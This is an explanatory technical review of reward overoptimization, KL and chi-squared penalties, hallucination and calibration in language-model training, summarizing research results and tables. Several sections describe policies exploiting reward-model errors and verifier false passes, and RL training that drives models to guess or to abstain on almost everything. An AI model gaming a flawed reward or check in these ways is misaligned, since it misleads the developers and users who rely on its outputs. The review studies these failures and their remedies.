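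Suppose the measured reward is the true reward plus an error, and that only the error is heavy-tailed. A policy with a tiny KL from the reference model can then have an enormous measured reward, while its true reward stays close to that model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary KL-penalized run would more likely increase both the reward and the KL. They consider the failure more likely when a developer caps the KL at a fixed value.

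They also show that if the true reward V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. Their printed proof assumes the limit it is meant to establish, but a direct argument works when the tails are light enough for the tilted policy to exist at every β. Since exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), tilting by the measured reward changes the distribution of V exactly as it would if there were no error. Tilting also shifts the distribution of X, which adds KL divergence without raising the true reward. If V and X are normal with equal variance, only half of the gain in measured reward is a gain in true reward.

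Real reward models look more like the light-tailed case. Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat, and the rewards were approximately normal. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. The highest-scoring sequence they found had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. A better search might find worse failures, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but doesn't prove, that the error is light-tailed too.

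If the reward model's errors are light-tailed, they must depend on true quality, because independent light-tailed errors would not produce the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality is normally distributed, and the reward model is exact for unusually good or bad responses but noisy for average ones. Nearly all responses with extremely high measured rewards are then average ones with large positive errors. Selecting more strongly for measured reward never raises true quality by much more than one standard deviation, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality.

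### Replacing KL with chi-squared

Chi-squared has a direct connection to reward-model error. Let e(y) be the error for response y, and let ε² be its average square over the reference model's responses. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Σ π(y) |e(y)| ≤ √C(π) · ε, where C(π) = Σ π(y) · π(y)/π_ref(y)

C(π) is one plus the chi-squared divergence with the generator (t − 1)². In the nonsense example, ε is 1 and C is about 101, so the bound on the average error is 10.05, close to the actual average error of 10. Penalizing the chi-squared divergence therefore limits how much less accurate the reward model can be on the policy's responses than on the reference model's.

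Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use this idea in χPO, a variant of DPO. It penalizes chi-squared plus KL, the mixed penalty that satisfies f-DPO's conditions. The only major change to the DPO loss is to replace log(π/π_ref) with

π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref)

For rewards between 0 and R, the optimal policy can increase a response's probability by a factor of at most roughly 1 + R/β. Under KL alone, the limit is exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 11 and 22,000.

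Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, χPO's true reward falls short of that of any chosen policy π* by at most a constant times

V e^(2R) √( C(π*) · log(|Π|/δ) / n )

Here n is the number of preference pairs, |Π| is the number of policies under consideration, and V bounds the differences in implied reward. The proof assumes that the policy family contains the optimum of the mixed penalty, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the pairs come from the reference model. The developer also has to tune β to C(π*), which is usually unknown. If the developer chooses β in advance instead, the bound depends on C(π*) rather than its square root.

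The guarantee depends only on how well the data cover π*, whereas DPO's depends on the worst-covered policy in the family. This guarantee does not ensure finding the best response. If π* always gives a response that the reference model produces once in a million samples, C(π*) is a million and the guarantee is useless without a vast dataset. The factor e^(2R) is also large, about 22,000 for R = 5.

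In one example from Huang and colleagues, a safe response has a reference probability of ½ and a true reward of ½. A bad response has a reference probability of 1/(2n) and a true reward of 0, but it appears in none of the n preference pairs, and the fitted reward model gives it a reward of 1. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, DPO produces the bad response 96% of the time and χPO 0.5% of the time. Raising β to 0.2 largely fixes this for DPO, which then gives the safe response 91% of the time. They also have a more elaborate example in which no β works for DPO.

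They also compared the methods on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The table gives win rates as judged by GPT-4o.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At its best setting, DPO was within the margin of error of χPO, but χPO was more robust to long training and a badly chosen β. This is partly because the same β gives a stronger penalty in χPO, which kept the policy closer to the reference model. χPO also got worse after four passes at β = 0.05, so it did not eliminate overoptimization.

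### Penalizing where a policy ends up

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, study a broader problem that includes robots and control systems. They call a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward in the situations that a base policy encounters. Measuring each reward in its own standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [ proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ]

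where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. An occupancy measure is the distribution of situations and actions that a policy encounters over time. With ρ = 0.9, the true reward must improve whenever the proxy gain exceeds 0.44√χ². The theorem does not promise that any policy will meet this condition.

The usual KL penalty compares the actions that two policies would take in the same situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step incurs only a small penalty, but over time the patient's glucose leaves the healthy range. A penalty on the difference between the policies' occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, accounts for this change. For a chatbot that writes a single response, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

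Laidlaw and colleagues tested each penalty with its best coefficient. Higher numbers are better. For the chatbot, the true reward came from a larger reward model.

| Penalty | Chatbot | Glucose control (thousands) | Traffic control (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.16 | −599.0 | −57.38 |
| KL, actions | 16.81 | −73.4 | −1.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | 16.94 | −74.8 | −1.29 |
| KL, occupancy | – | −48.9 | −1.25 |
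| Chi-squared, occupancy | – | −47.6 | −1.15 |
| Base policy, no RL | 16.37 | −72.6 | −2.28 |

For the chatbot, KL prevented the collapse almost as well as chi-squared, but chi-squared gave more consistent results and worked over a wider range of coefficients. In glucose control, penalizing divergence in occupancy instead of actions mattered far more than the choice of divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction between actions and occupancy to matter for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

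### Dropping the penalty in RLVR

When an automatic check supplies the reward, the model has no learned reward model to exploit, which removes much of the reason for a KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025) drops the penalty because a model that learns long reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. Its reward is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise, and a bounded reward like this rules out catastrophic Goodhart. Shah and colleagues note that others have also argued for dropping the penalty because the model can then explore more and training needs less memory.

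Other results favor keeping the KL penalty. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the penalty made long training runs more stable and sustained their entropy. But as the policy moved away from the reference model, the penalty began to dominate the loss, so the trainers periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. *APO* (2025) trained a model to reason about images and text. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and led for most of the run, but its reasoning scores later declined, and it was consistently worse on general benchmarks.

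Automatic checks can also be wrong. Suppose the reference model gives a correct answer 10% of the time and a wrong answer that passes the check 1% of the time. Both get the same reward, so under the KL penalty the tilted policy keeps the reference model's 10-to-1 ratio between them. As β shrinks toward zero, the wrong answers that pass rise from 1% of all responses to about 9%.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found a case in which the KL penalty did harm. Training without the penalty made false passes rarer than in the reference model's mixture, but raising β to 0.3 removed that benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the general point that a KL penalty bounds how far the policy moves but not in which direction, so it guarantees few false passes only if the reference model produces few and the KL stays small.

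### The case for KL

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty reward without correcting the reward. That is fair, but the penalty can still help. In the chatbot experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues, RL without a penalty cut the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16, while RL with a KL penalty raised it slightly. χPO beat DPO by only 0.7 points at DPO's standard setting. Lambert's textbook describes KL as the most popular form of regularization in RLHF as of 2026 and notes that many alternatives disappear in the next generation of models.

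KL is also easy to estimate from the log-ratios of sampled tokens, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Chi-squared requires averaging the probability ratio itself, which varies far more. If the log-ratios of whole responses are normally distributed and the KL is 10 nats, a hundred samples estimate the KL to within about 0.4 nats. Estimating chi-squared to within a factor of two would take hundreds of millions of samples, because extremely rare responses contribute most of its value. χPO avoids this by training on a fixed set of pairs, but an online method with a chi-squared penalty has to keep the policy close enough to the reference model for the ratios to stay manageable.

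## Does forward KL make language models hallucinate?

Forward KL can contribute to hallucination, meaning plausible but false statements. But most of the evidence suggests that hallucination comes from missing knowledge and from targets that favor guessing over saying "I don't know".

The argument that forward KL causes hallucination starts from mode-covering. A model with limited capacity trained on forward KL puts some probability on responses between the valid ones, as in the independent-token example, and in factual writing many of these are false. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) makes the first part of this argument, warning that forward KL can make a student with limited capacity too diffuse. Another version of the argument is that forward KL also forces the model to cover errors in the data.

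### Loss truncation

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, made both arguments. They read 300 headlines from Gigaword, a dataset that pairs news text with headlines, and found that 35% contained facts missing from the text. One headline included "Thursday" although the story gave no day. The headlines with unsupported facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others, and made up more than 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40.

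Loss truncation first trains a model on all the data, then continues training while skipping the examples with the highest loss. Kang and Hashimoto justify it through total variation (TV), which no single bad example can dominate. If p is the data distribution and p_t is what remains after dropping a fraction c, then

TV(p, π)² ≤ ½ KL(p_t ‖ π) + 2c + c²

Suppose a model never produces the bad fifth of its data and matches the rest perfectly. Its forward KL to the full data is infinite, but its total variation is only 0.2, and the bound on it is 0.66. Total variation never exceeds 1, however, so the bound is uninformative once c, the fraction of data dropped, is above about 0.41. Kang and Hashimoto dropped 60% of the headlines in their main experiment, so their theorem provides no guarantee there.

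They asked crowd workers how much of the information in each generated headline appeared in the article.

| Headlines | Factual accuracy score |
|---|---|
| Loss truncation with rejection sampling | 3.79 |
| Written by people | 3.63 |
| Ordinary training, beam search (a search for high-probability text) | 3.51 |
| Ordinary training, direct sampling | 2.96 |

The top score reflects both loss truncation and rejection sampling, which draws many headlines and returns one from the most probable tenth. With direct sampling, truncation raised a score for human-judged quality from 0.58 to 0.70 and lowered a diversity score from 0.98 to 0.88. Rejection sampling then cut diversity to 0.12. High loss is also an imperfect sign of a bad example. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) found that truncation shortened generated stories from 511 to 384 tokens because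 it had dropped long examples.

Loss truncation still minimizes a forward KL, but to p_t instead of p. Its success is therefore better evidence that the original target is a problem than that forward KL is. A flexible model that matched all the Gigaword headlines would invent facts about 35% of the time under either KL direction. The f-DPG summarization experiment held the target fixed, and Jensen–Shannon beat forward KL, though noisy gradients may explain the difference.

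### A birthday the model does not know

If someone asks a model for the birthday of a person it has no information about, and all 365 dates are equally likely, a forward-KL fit gives each date a probability of 1/365. A reverse-KL fit might concentrate on one date if the model is limited or training is short, but even that is doubtful, because Zucchet and Linderman show that reverse KL behaves like forward KL as the target becomes flat.

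Both models are wrong 99.7% of the time, because a guessed date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right however the model chooses it. Lower entropy only makes the model repeat the same wrong date more often.

The model needs another response, such as "I don't know", and a target that favors it. Suppose a right answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0. If the model's best answer has probability q of being right, answering earns q on average and abstaining earns nothing. The model should then guess even when q is 1/365. If a wrong answer earns −1, answering earns

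q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

so abstaining is better whenever q is below one half. To make the model answer only above some other confidence t, a trainer can set the penalty to t/(1 − t). For t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points.

### Why calibrated models make errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, connect forward KL to hallucination more directly. In a similar example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

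Their theorem compares generating responses with judging them. Let V be the set of valid responses and E the set of plausible errors, and suppose the training data contain no errors. The judging task presents an equal mix of samples from the data distribution and random errors. The language model serves as the judge, accepting a response as valid if it gives that response a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Then

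generation error ≥ 2 · (judging error) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the responses it accepts and their total probability in the data.

The judge can fail by accepting errors or by rejecting valid responses. Each error it accepts has a probability of at least 1/|E| when the model generates text, but only 1/(2|E|) in the judging task, which gives the factor of 2. Each valid response it rejects has little probability under the model. A calibrated model must give all rejected responses together as much probability as the data do, so most of that probability must fall on errors.

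For 1,000 unfamiliar people, there are 1,000 true birthday statements and 364,000 false ones. A model that spreads its probability evenly gives each statement 1/365,000, just below the threshold, so it judges them all false. Its judging error is one half and δ is zero. The theorem therefore implies that at least 99.7% of the statements it generates are false, which matches the actual rate.

If the model instead abandons calibration and picks one date for each person, δ rises to about 0.997 and the bound falls to roughly zero, but the model is still wrong 99.7% of the time.

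The argument uses forward KL to explain why δ is small. If δ were not zero, multiplying the probabilities of all accepted responses by a common factor and renormalizing could lower the cross-entropy loss. A model that can make this adjustment will therefore have a small δ after training. After pretraining, it asserts facts about as often as its training data does, including facts it could not learn.

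Kalai and colleagues also estimate how many such facts there are. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get roughly 20% or more of birthdays wrong, because the number of facts seen once indicates how many others the data never mention. This result assumes that the answers are random and unrelated to one another. The guarantee is weaker with less data, and by their formula the minimum error rate falls from about 19% with a billion training examples to about 8% with a million.

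Under the definition used in an earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one (*Innovation*, 2026). The 2025 theorem instead allows any division of plausible responses into valid ones and errors.

A limited model can also make errors on facts that appear often. Kalai and colleagues consider a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model makes the same prediction for each and must be wrong at least half the time on average. These errors come from misspecification, as critics of forward KL assume, but changing the divergence would not remove them.

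The theorem does not make hallucination unavoidable in a finished product. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, although it fits its training data badly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the research, therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

### Grading that rewards guesses

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist through later training because most tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. They propose stating in each question the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can adjust to it.

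A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested four leading models from late 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. Its remedy was to generate two answers and abstain if the model judged them inconsistent. The error rates below were calculated from the reported scores.

| Model | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
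|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy for all four models, but it improves every score when each error carries a 1-point penalty. When the question stated the scoring rule, the remedy looked better even with no penalty. That comparison is less informative because, in that case, Kalai and colleagues had the models choose the better of their two answers instead of abstaining.

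This is good evidence that grading can discourage a useful fix, but it doesn't measure how much benchmark scores have affected the way companies train models. In RL, the effect is more direct because the grade is the reward.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

SFT can also teach a model to try to answer questions whose answers it doesn't know. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this with PaLM 2-S, an older Google model, on questions about people, places and works. It classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer in many samples from each of ten different prompts.

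The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion. Stopping early avoided most of the damage. In the most extreme case, the researchers trained only on unknown facts until the model had memorized them all. Its accuracy on test facts it had previously answered reliably was then 55.8%, compared with 95.6% with early stopping.

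They also tried replacing the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know". The table shows the results when half of the training facts were unknown. The shares of right and wrong answers are out of all test questions.

| Training label for unknown facts | Length of training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Stopped early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
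| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| Correct answer | Until memorized | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Until memorized | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

Both versions use SFT and therefore forward KL, so comparing them isolates the effect of the target. Changing the labels cut wrong answers by more than half, but it also lost some right ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarizes a finding from other researchers that fits this result: a fine-tuned model's answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers it saw for unfamiliar questions in training.

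In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the hallucination that follows fine-tuning to forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it already knew peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points, but stayed high when they left out the unknown facts.

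They then penalized the model for moving away from a copy saved before it saw the unknown facts, using forward KL with the copy as the target. Accuracy on the other known facts now fell by only about 2 points, and the model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% under ordinary SFT. Forward KL protected the model's knowledge here because the target contained that knowledge.

In another experiment, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model facts about invented locations, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with random identifiers. After a million such facts, accuracy on real locations fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by no more than 4 with the identifiers. The loss and the kind of answer were the same in both cases, so interference between similar names seems to be the main cause. But they count only wrong answers to questions the model used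 to get right, so the experiment doesn't show whether SFT also makes a model more willing to guess about things it never knew.

Switching from forward to reverse KL might reduce the forgetting indirectly, by reducing how many new facts the model learns. In the earlier self-distillation experiments, the model learned far fewer new facts with reverse KL than with forward KL, and Kaplan and colleagues found that forgetting rises with the number of new facts learned.

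### How RL affects abstention

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on mathematics with PPO. They then asked the models unanswerable questions and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. Every model refused less often after the training. On one set of unanswerable word problems, the refusal rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%.

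In ordinary RL training, every problem had an answer and a refusal got the same reward as a wrong answer, so refusing never gave a higher reward than answering. Song, Shi and Zhao then replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions and gave a reward of 1 for refusing those. Each cell shows the result of ordinary RL, followed by the result with the unanswerable problems included.

| Model | Refusals, unanswerable word problems | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, competition mathematics |
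|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |

The algorithm stayed the same, so these gains come from the new problems and the reward for refusing them. The smallest model needed a larger share of unanswerable problems to learn to refuse reliably. The factual results are harder to interpret. None of the answerable tests covered general facts, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%.

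Penalizing wrong answers also preserves abstention. *TruthRL* (2025) found that a right-or-wrong reward quickly drove abstention to nearly zero, while giving 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer maintained it. But *KARL* (2026) reports that with this reward, models sometimes began to abstain on almost everything early in training.

The collapse happens because GRPO compares responses to the same question with each other. If seven of eight responses are wrong and one abstains, the abstention gets the highest reward in its group and becomes more likely, even if the model could have learned the answer with more training. Once all eight responses abstain, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing more from that question.

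*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) addresses this by giving a higher reward for abstaining on questions that an earlier version of the model rarely answered correctly, and by adjusting the reward during training if the model refuses too often or too rarely. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the size of the abstention reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. But a fixed penalty suits only one level of risk. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that a developer who wants a different level generally has to retrain the model or use a different one.

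### Rewards for longer answers

Long answers can be partly true, so a single right-or-wrong reward is too crude. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds a reward for each reasoning sentence that the available evidence supports. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that rewarding factuality alone can have unintended results. For example, a model can get perfect precision by stating one safe fact and stopping.

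*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines precision, the share of claims that are true, with recall, the share of relevant facts that the answer includes. If ten facts are relevant, an answer with only two claims, both true, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%. An answer with eight true claims and two false ones scores 80% on both. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) also rewards coverage, using a checklist of the information each answer should contain. A trainer who wants broad answers can therefore reward breadth directly, without a mode-covering divergence.

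### When the target knows more than the model

The direction of the KL matters more when the target depends on facts that the model lacks. Suppose a reference model, when asked for a person's birthday, answers "I don't know" 10% of the time and otherwise gives a random date. A checker with the correct birthdays gives a reward of 1 for the right date and 0 for abstaining. With β = 0.1, the tilted policy for each person puts at least 98% of its probability on the true date. The model can't match these targets because it has no information about which date belongs to whom, so it has to give everyone the same distribution.

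Minimizing forward KL makes the model match the average of the targets. Minimizing reverse KL averages their log-probabilities instead, which heavily penalizes a date that is wrong for almost everyone. The table shows how often the best model for each divergence abstains.

| Reward for a wrong date | Forward KL (weighted SFT) | Reverse KL (KL-regularized RL) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 9.8% |
| −1 | 0.2% | 99.96% |

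Weighted SFT gives its largest weights to lucky guesses, so it teaches the model to name a date even when the checker penalizes errors. RL also takes into account the many guesses that fail. But reverse KL is not enough by itself, since without the penalty the model still names a date about 90% of the time. Forward KL can also teach the model to abstain if the training data use "I don't know" as the answer for people the model doesn't know, as in the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues.

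The dates are wrong because the model lacks the knowledge, and in the experiments above, changing the target greatly changed how often models abstained. Changing the direction of the KL has an equally large effect in this example, but that result is calculated for exact optima, and the experiments don't test it. Running weighted SFT and KL-regularized RL from the same model, with the same β and the same penalty for errors, would test it. If the calculation carries over to real training, the SFT model should guess on unfamiliar questions and the RL model should abstain.

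## Why does calibration change between supervised training and RL?

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are correct. Calibration changes between supervised training and RL mostly because their objectives differ. Supervised training minimizes log loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. RL with a reward for correct answers maximizes the average reward, which is highest when the model always gives the answer most likely to be right, even if that answer is often wrong.

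### Why log loss rewards honest probabilities

Suppose a question has two possible answers. A is right with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and the model gives A a probability of q. Its average log loss is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The average log loss is the entropy of the true distribution (0.61 nats) plus a forward KL, so it is lowest when the model gives A its true probability, q = 0.7. A model that gives A 99% has an average loss of 1.39 nats, because the loss is large whenever B is right. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if reporting the true probabilities gets the best average score, and log loss is one example.

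If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

which is highest at q = 1. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) concludes that models trained on such a reward should end up overconfident.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence alone would lower its log loss. If a model is right 60% of the time when it is 70% confident, lowering its confidence to 60% on those questions would reduce the loss by about 0.02 nats. They assume that pretraining finds such improvements whenever they are easy to learn, which is plausible but not part of the proof.

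### When entropy equals loss

Zucchet and Linderman also use their result about excess entropy and forward KL to derive an identity that is easy to check on real models. Once cross-entropy training reaches a stationary point, where small changes to the weights no longer affect the loss, the model's average next-token entropy equals its average loss on the training data.

To see why, multiply all the scores that go into the softmax by 1 + ε. For small ε, the loss changes at a rate of

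(average score of tokens sampled from the model) − (average score of tokens in the data)

Scaling the output layer's weights scales every token's score by the same factor. At a stationary point of the supervised loss, the loss's rate of change with respect to this factor must be zero, which means that tokens sampled from the model and tokens in the data have the same average score over the training contexts. A token's log-probability is its score minus a constant shared by every token in that context, so the average log-probabilities are also equal. The model's entropy therefore equals its loss, since these are the two averages with the sign reversed.

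In the two-answer example, the model's entropy and loss are both 0.61 nats when q = 0.7. When q = 0.99, the entropy falls to 0.06 nats and the loss rises to 1.39. A loss above the entropy is a sign of overconfidence. However, a model can satisfy the identity without being calibrated, because overconfidence in some contexts can cancel underconfidence in others.

Zucchet and Linderman tested it on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and on eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion. Entropy closely matched loss at the end of pretraining, although developers usually stop before training has converged. For OLMo 2, the match also held on the SFT data after SFT.

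SFT probably made the models overconfident on the pretraining data. Their entropy fell there too, but SFT doesn't train a model to predict web text better. Minimizing log loss keeps a model calibrated on the data it is currently training on, but not necessarily on the data it learned from earlier.

### An example that isolates the target

Suppose a model is given many prompts that it cannot tell apart. The right answer is A for 70% of them and B for the other 30%, and the base model already gives A a probability of 70%. SFT on the true answers keeps that probability at 70%.

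In one round of filtered SFT, the model answers A 70% of the time and is right in 70% of those cases, so 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of all samples are correct As, and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 are correct Bs. Training on these correct samples raises the probability of A to 0.49/0.58, or about 84%. Second and third rounds, each with fresh samples from the latest model, raise it to 93% and 97%.

A has an average reward of 0.7 and B has an average reward of 0.3. The optimal policy for KL-regularized RL with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.4/0.1) ≈ 55, which gives A a probability of about 99%.

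| Training | Probability of A | Sampled answers that are right | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, or SFT on true answers | 70% | 58% | 0.61 |
| One round of filtering | 84% | 64% | 0.68 |
| RL, β = 0.1 | 99% | 70% | 1.46 |

RL makes the model's probabilities much less calibrated but improves its answers, because the calibrated model gives the less likely answer 30% of the time. The overconfidence comes from the target policy, which gives the more likely answer 99% of the time. The model can represent this policy exactly, so minimizing forward KL to it would also lead to 99%.

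This conclusion depends on treating all the prompts as one, with an average reward. If a checker instead sets a separate target for each prompt, the model can't match them all, and the direction of the KL matters, as it did with the unknown birthdays. Reverse KL still leads to 99%, while forward KL gives 70%. Filtering gives 84% only because prompts whose answer is A supply more surviving samples. If the trainer kept the same number of correct samples for every prompt, filtering would also give 70%.

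### Calibration over meanings

The probability of a single token is a poor measure of confidence in an open-ended answer, since a model might write the same answer as "Paris" or "It's Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran over 650 evaluations on mathematics and factual questions, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

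Base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small base models did about as well as large ones. Post-trained models were often overconfident. Of three versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and the SFT model were better calibrated than the one trained with SFT and then DPO, which was poorly calibrated.

Training with log loss did not make base models well calibrated when they reasoned step by step. On mathematics they were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training can correct a model's confidence only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to arrive at each answer. On a hard problem, it can't predict this until it has worked through the problem. To test the idea, the researchers trained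 small add-ons to predict a model's answers directly from the question. Models whose answers were easy to predict this way were better calibrated.

### Measurements after preference training and RL

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou et al., 2025) attributes the observation that preference training harms calibration to OpenAI's 2023 work on GPT-4. But GPT-4 could still be fairly well calibrated. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on medical exam questions, the answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers were right 55% of the time at a similar probability.

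The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Xiao and colleagues measured errors of 0.14 to 0.20 on multiple-choice questions for four open models trained with DPO or RLHF. They chose these models partly for their poor calibration, so the figures are not typical of all post-trained models.

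Their explanation differs from the 70/30 example. They argue that preference training makes the model favor the winning response more strongly than people do, and that this carries over to the choice between options A, B, C and D. That would fit DPO's hard labels, which keep widening the reward gap. If so, the model may be even more overconfident than the tilted policy.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B through RLVR with GRPO and tested it on the 2024 AIME. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Although the model became more accurate, a measure of calibration error that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

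It isn't clear what this confidence measures. The paper's formula multiplies the probabilities of all tokens in a response, but for a long solution the product would normally be far below 0.88. The reported figure may be the average probability per token, which need not match the probability that the answer is correct.

Ma and colleagues also claim to prove that, without an entropy bonus, every policy that maximizes accuracy puts all its probability on one response. They show only that at least one optimal policy does this, because any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward. Overconfidence on new problems must have a further cause, such as the model's inability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

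### Repairing token probabilities

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's scores by a number T before the softmax. A T above 1 flattens the distribution without changing which answer is most likely. If the developer picks the T that minimizes log loss on a set of labeled questions, the model's average entropy on that set again equals its average log loss, because the two are equal whenever rescaling the scores can't reduce the loss.

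A single temperature T can't correct the policy's probabilities on every question. In the 70/30 example, T = 5.7 brings the RL policy's probability of A back from 99% to 70%. On another group of prompts where A is right 90% of the time, the same RL and the same T would give A a probability of 86%.

Xiao and colleagues compared temperature scaling with what they call calibration-aware fine-tuning, fitting each method on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The table gives calibration error on 2,000 similar questions and, after the slash, on science questions from a dataset not used in fitting.

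| Model | After DPO or RLHF | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.024 / 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.060 / 0.022 | 0.038 / 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.054 / 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.065 / 0.042 |

Fine-tuning did better than temperature scaling on the similar questions for all four models, but on the new dataset temperature scaling did as well or better for two of them. Fine-tuning also raised accuracy on the similar questions by 1 to 4 percentage points, which temperature scaling cannot do.

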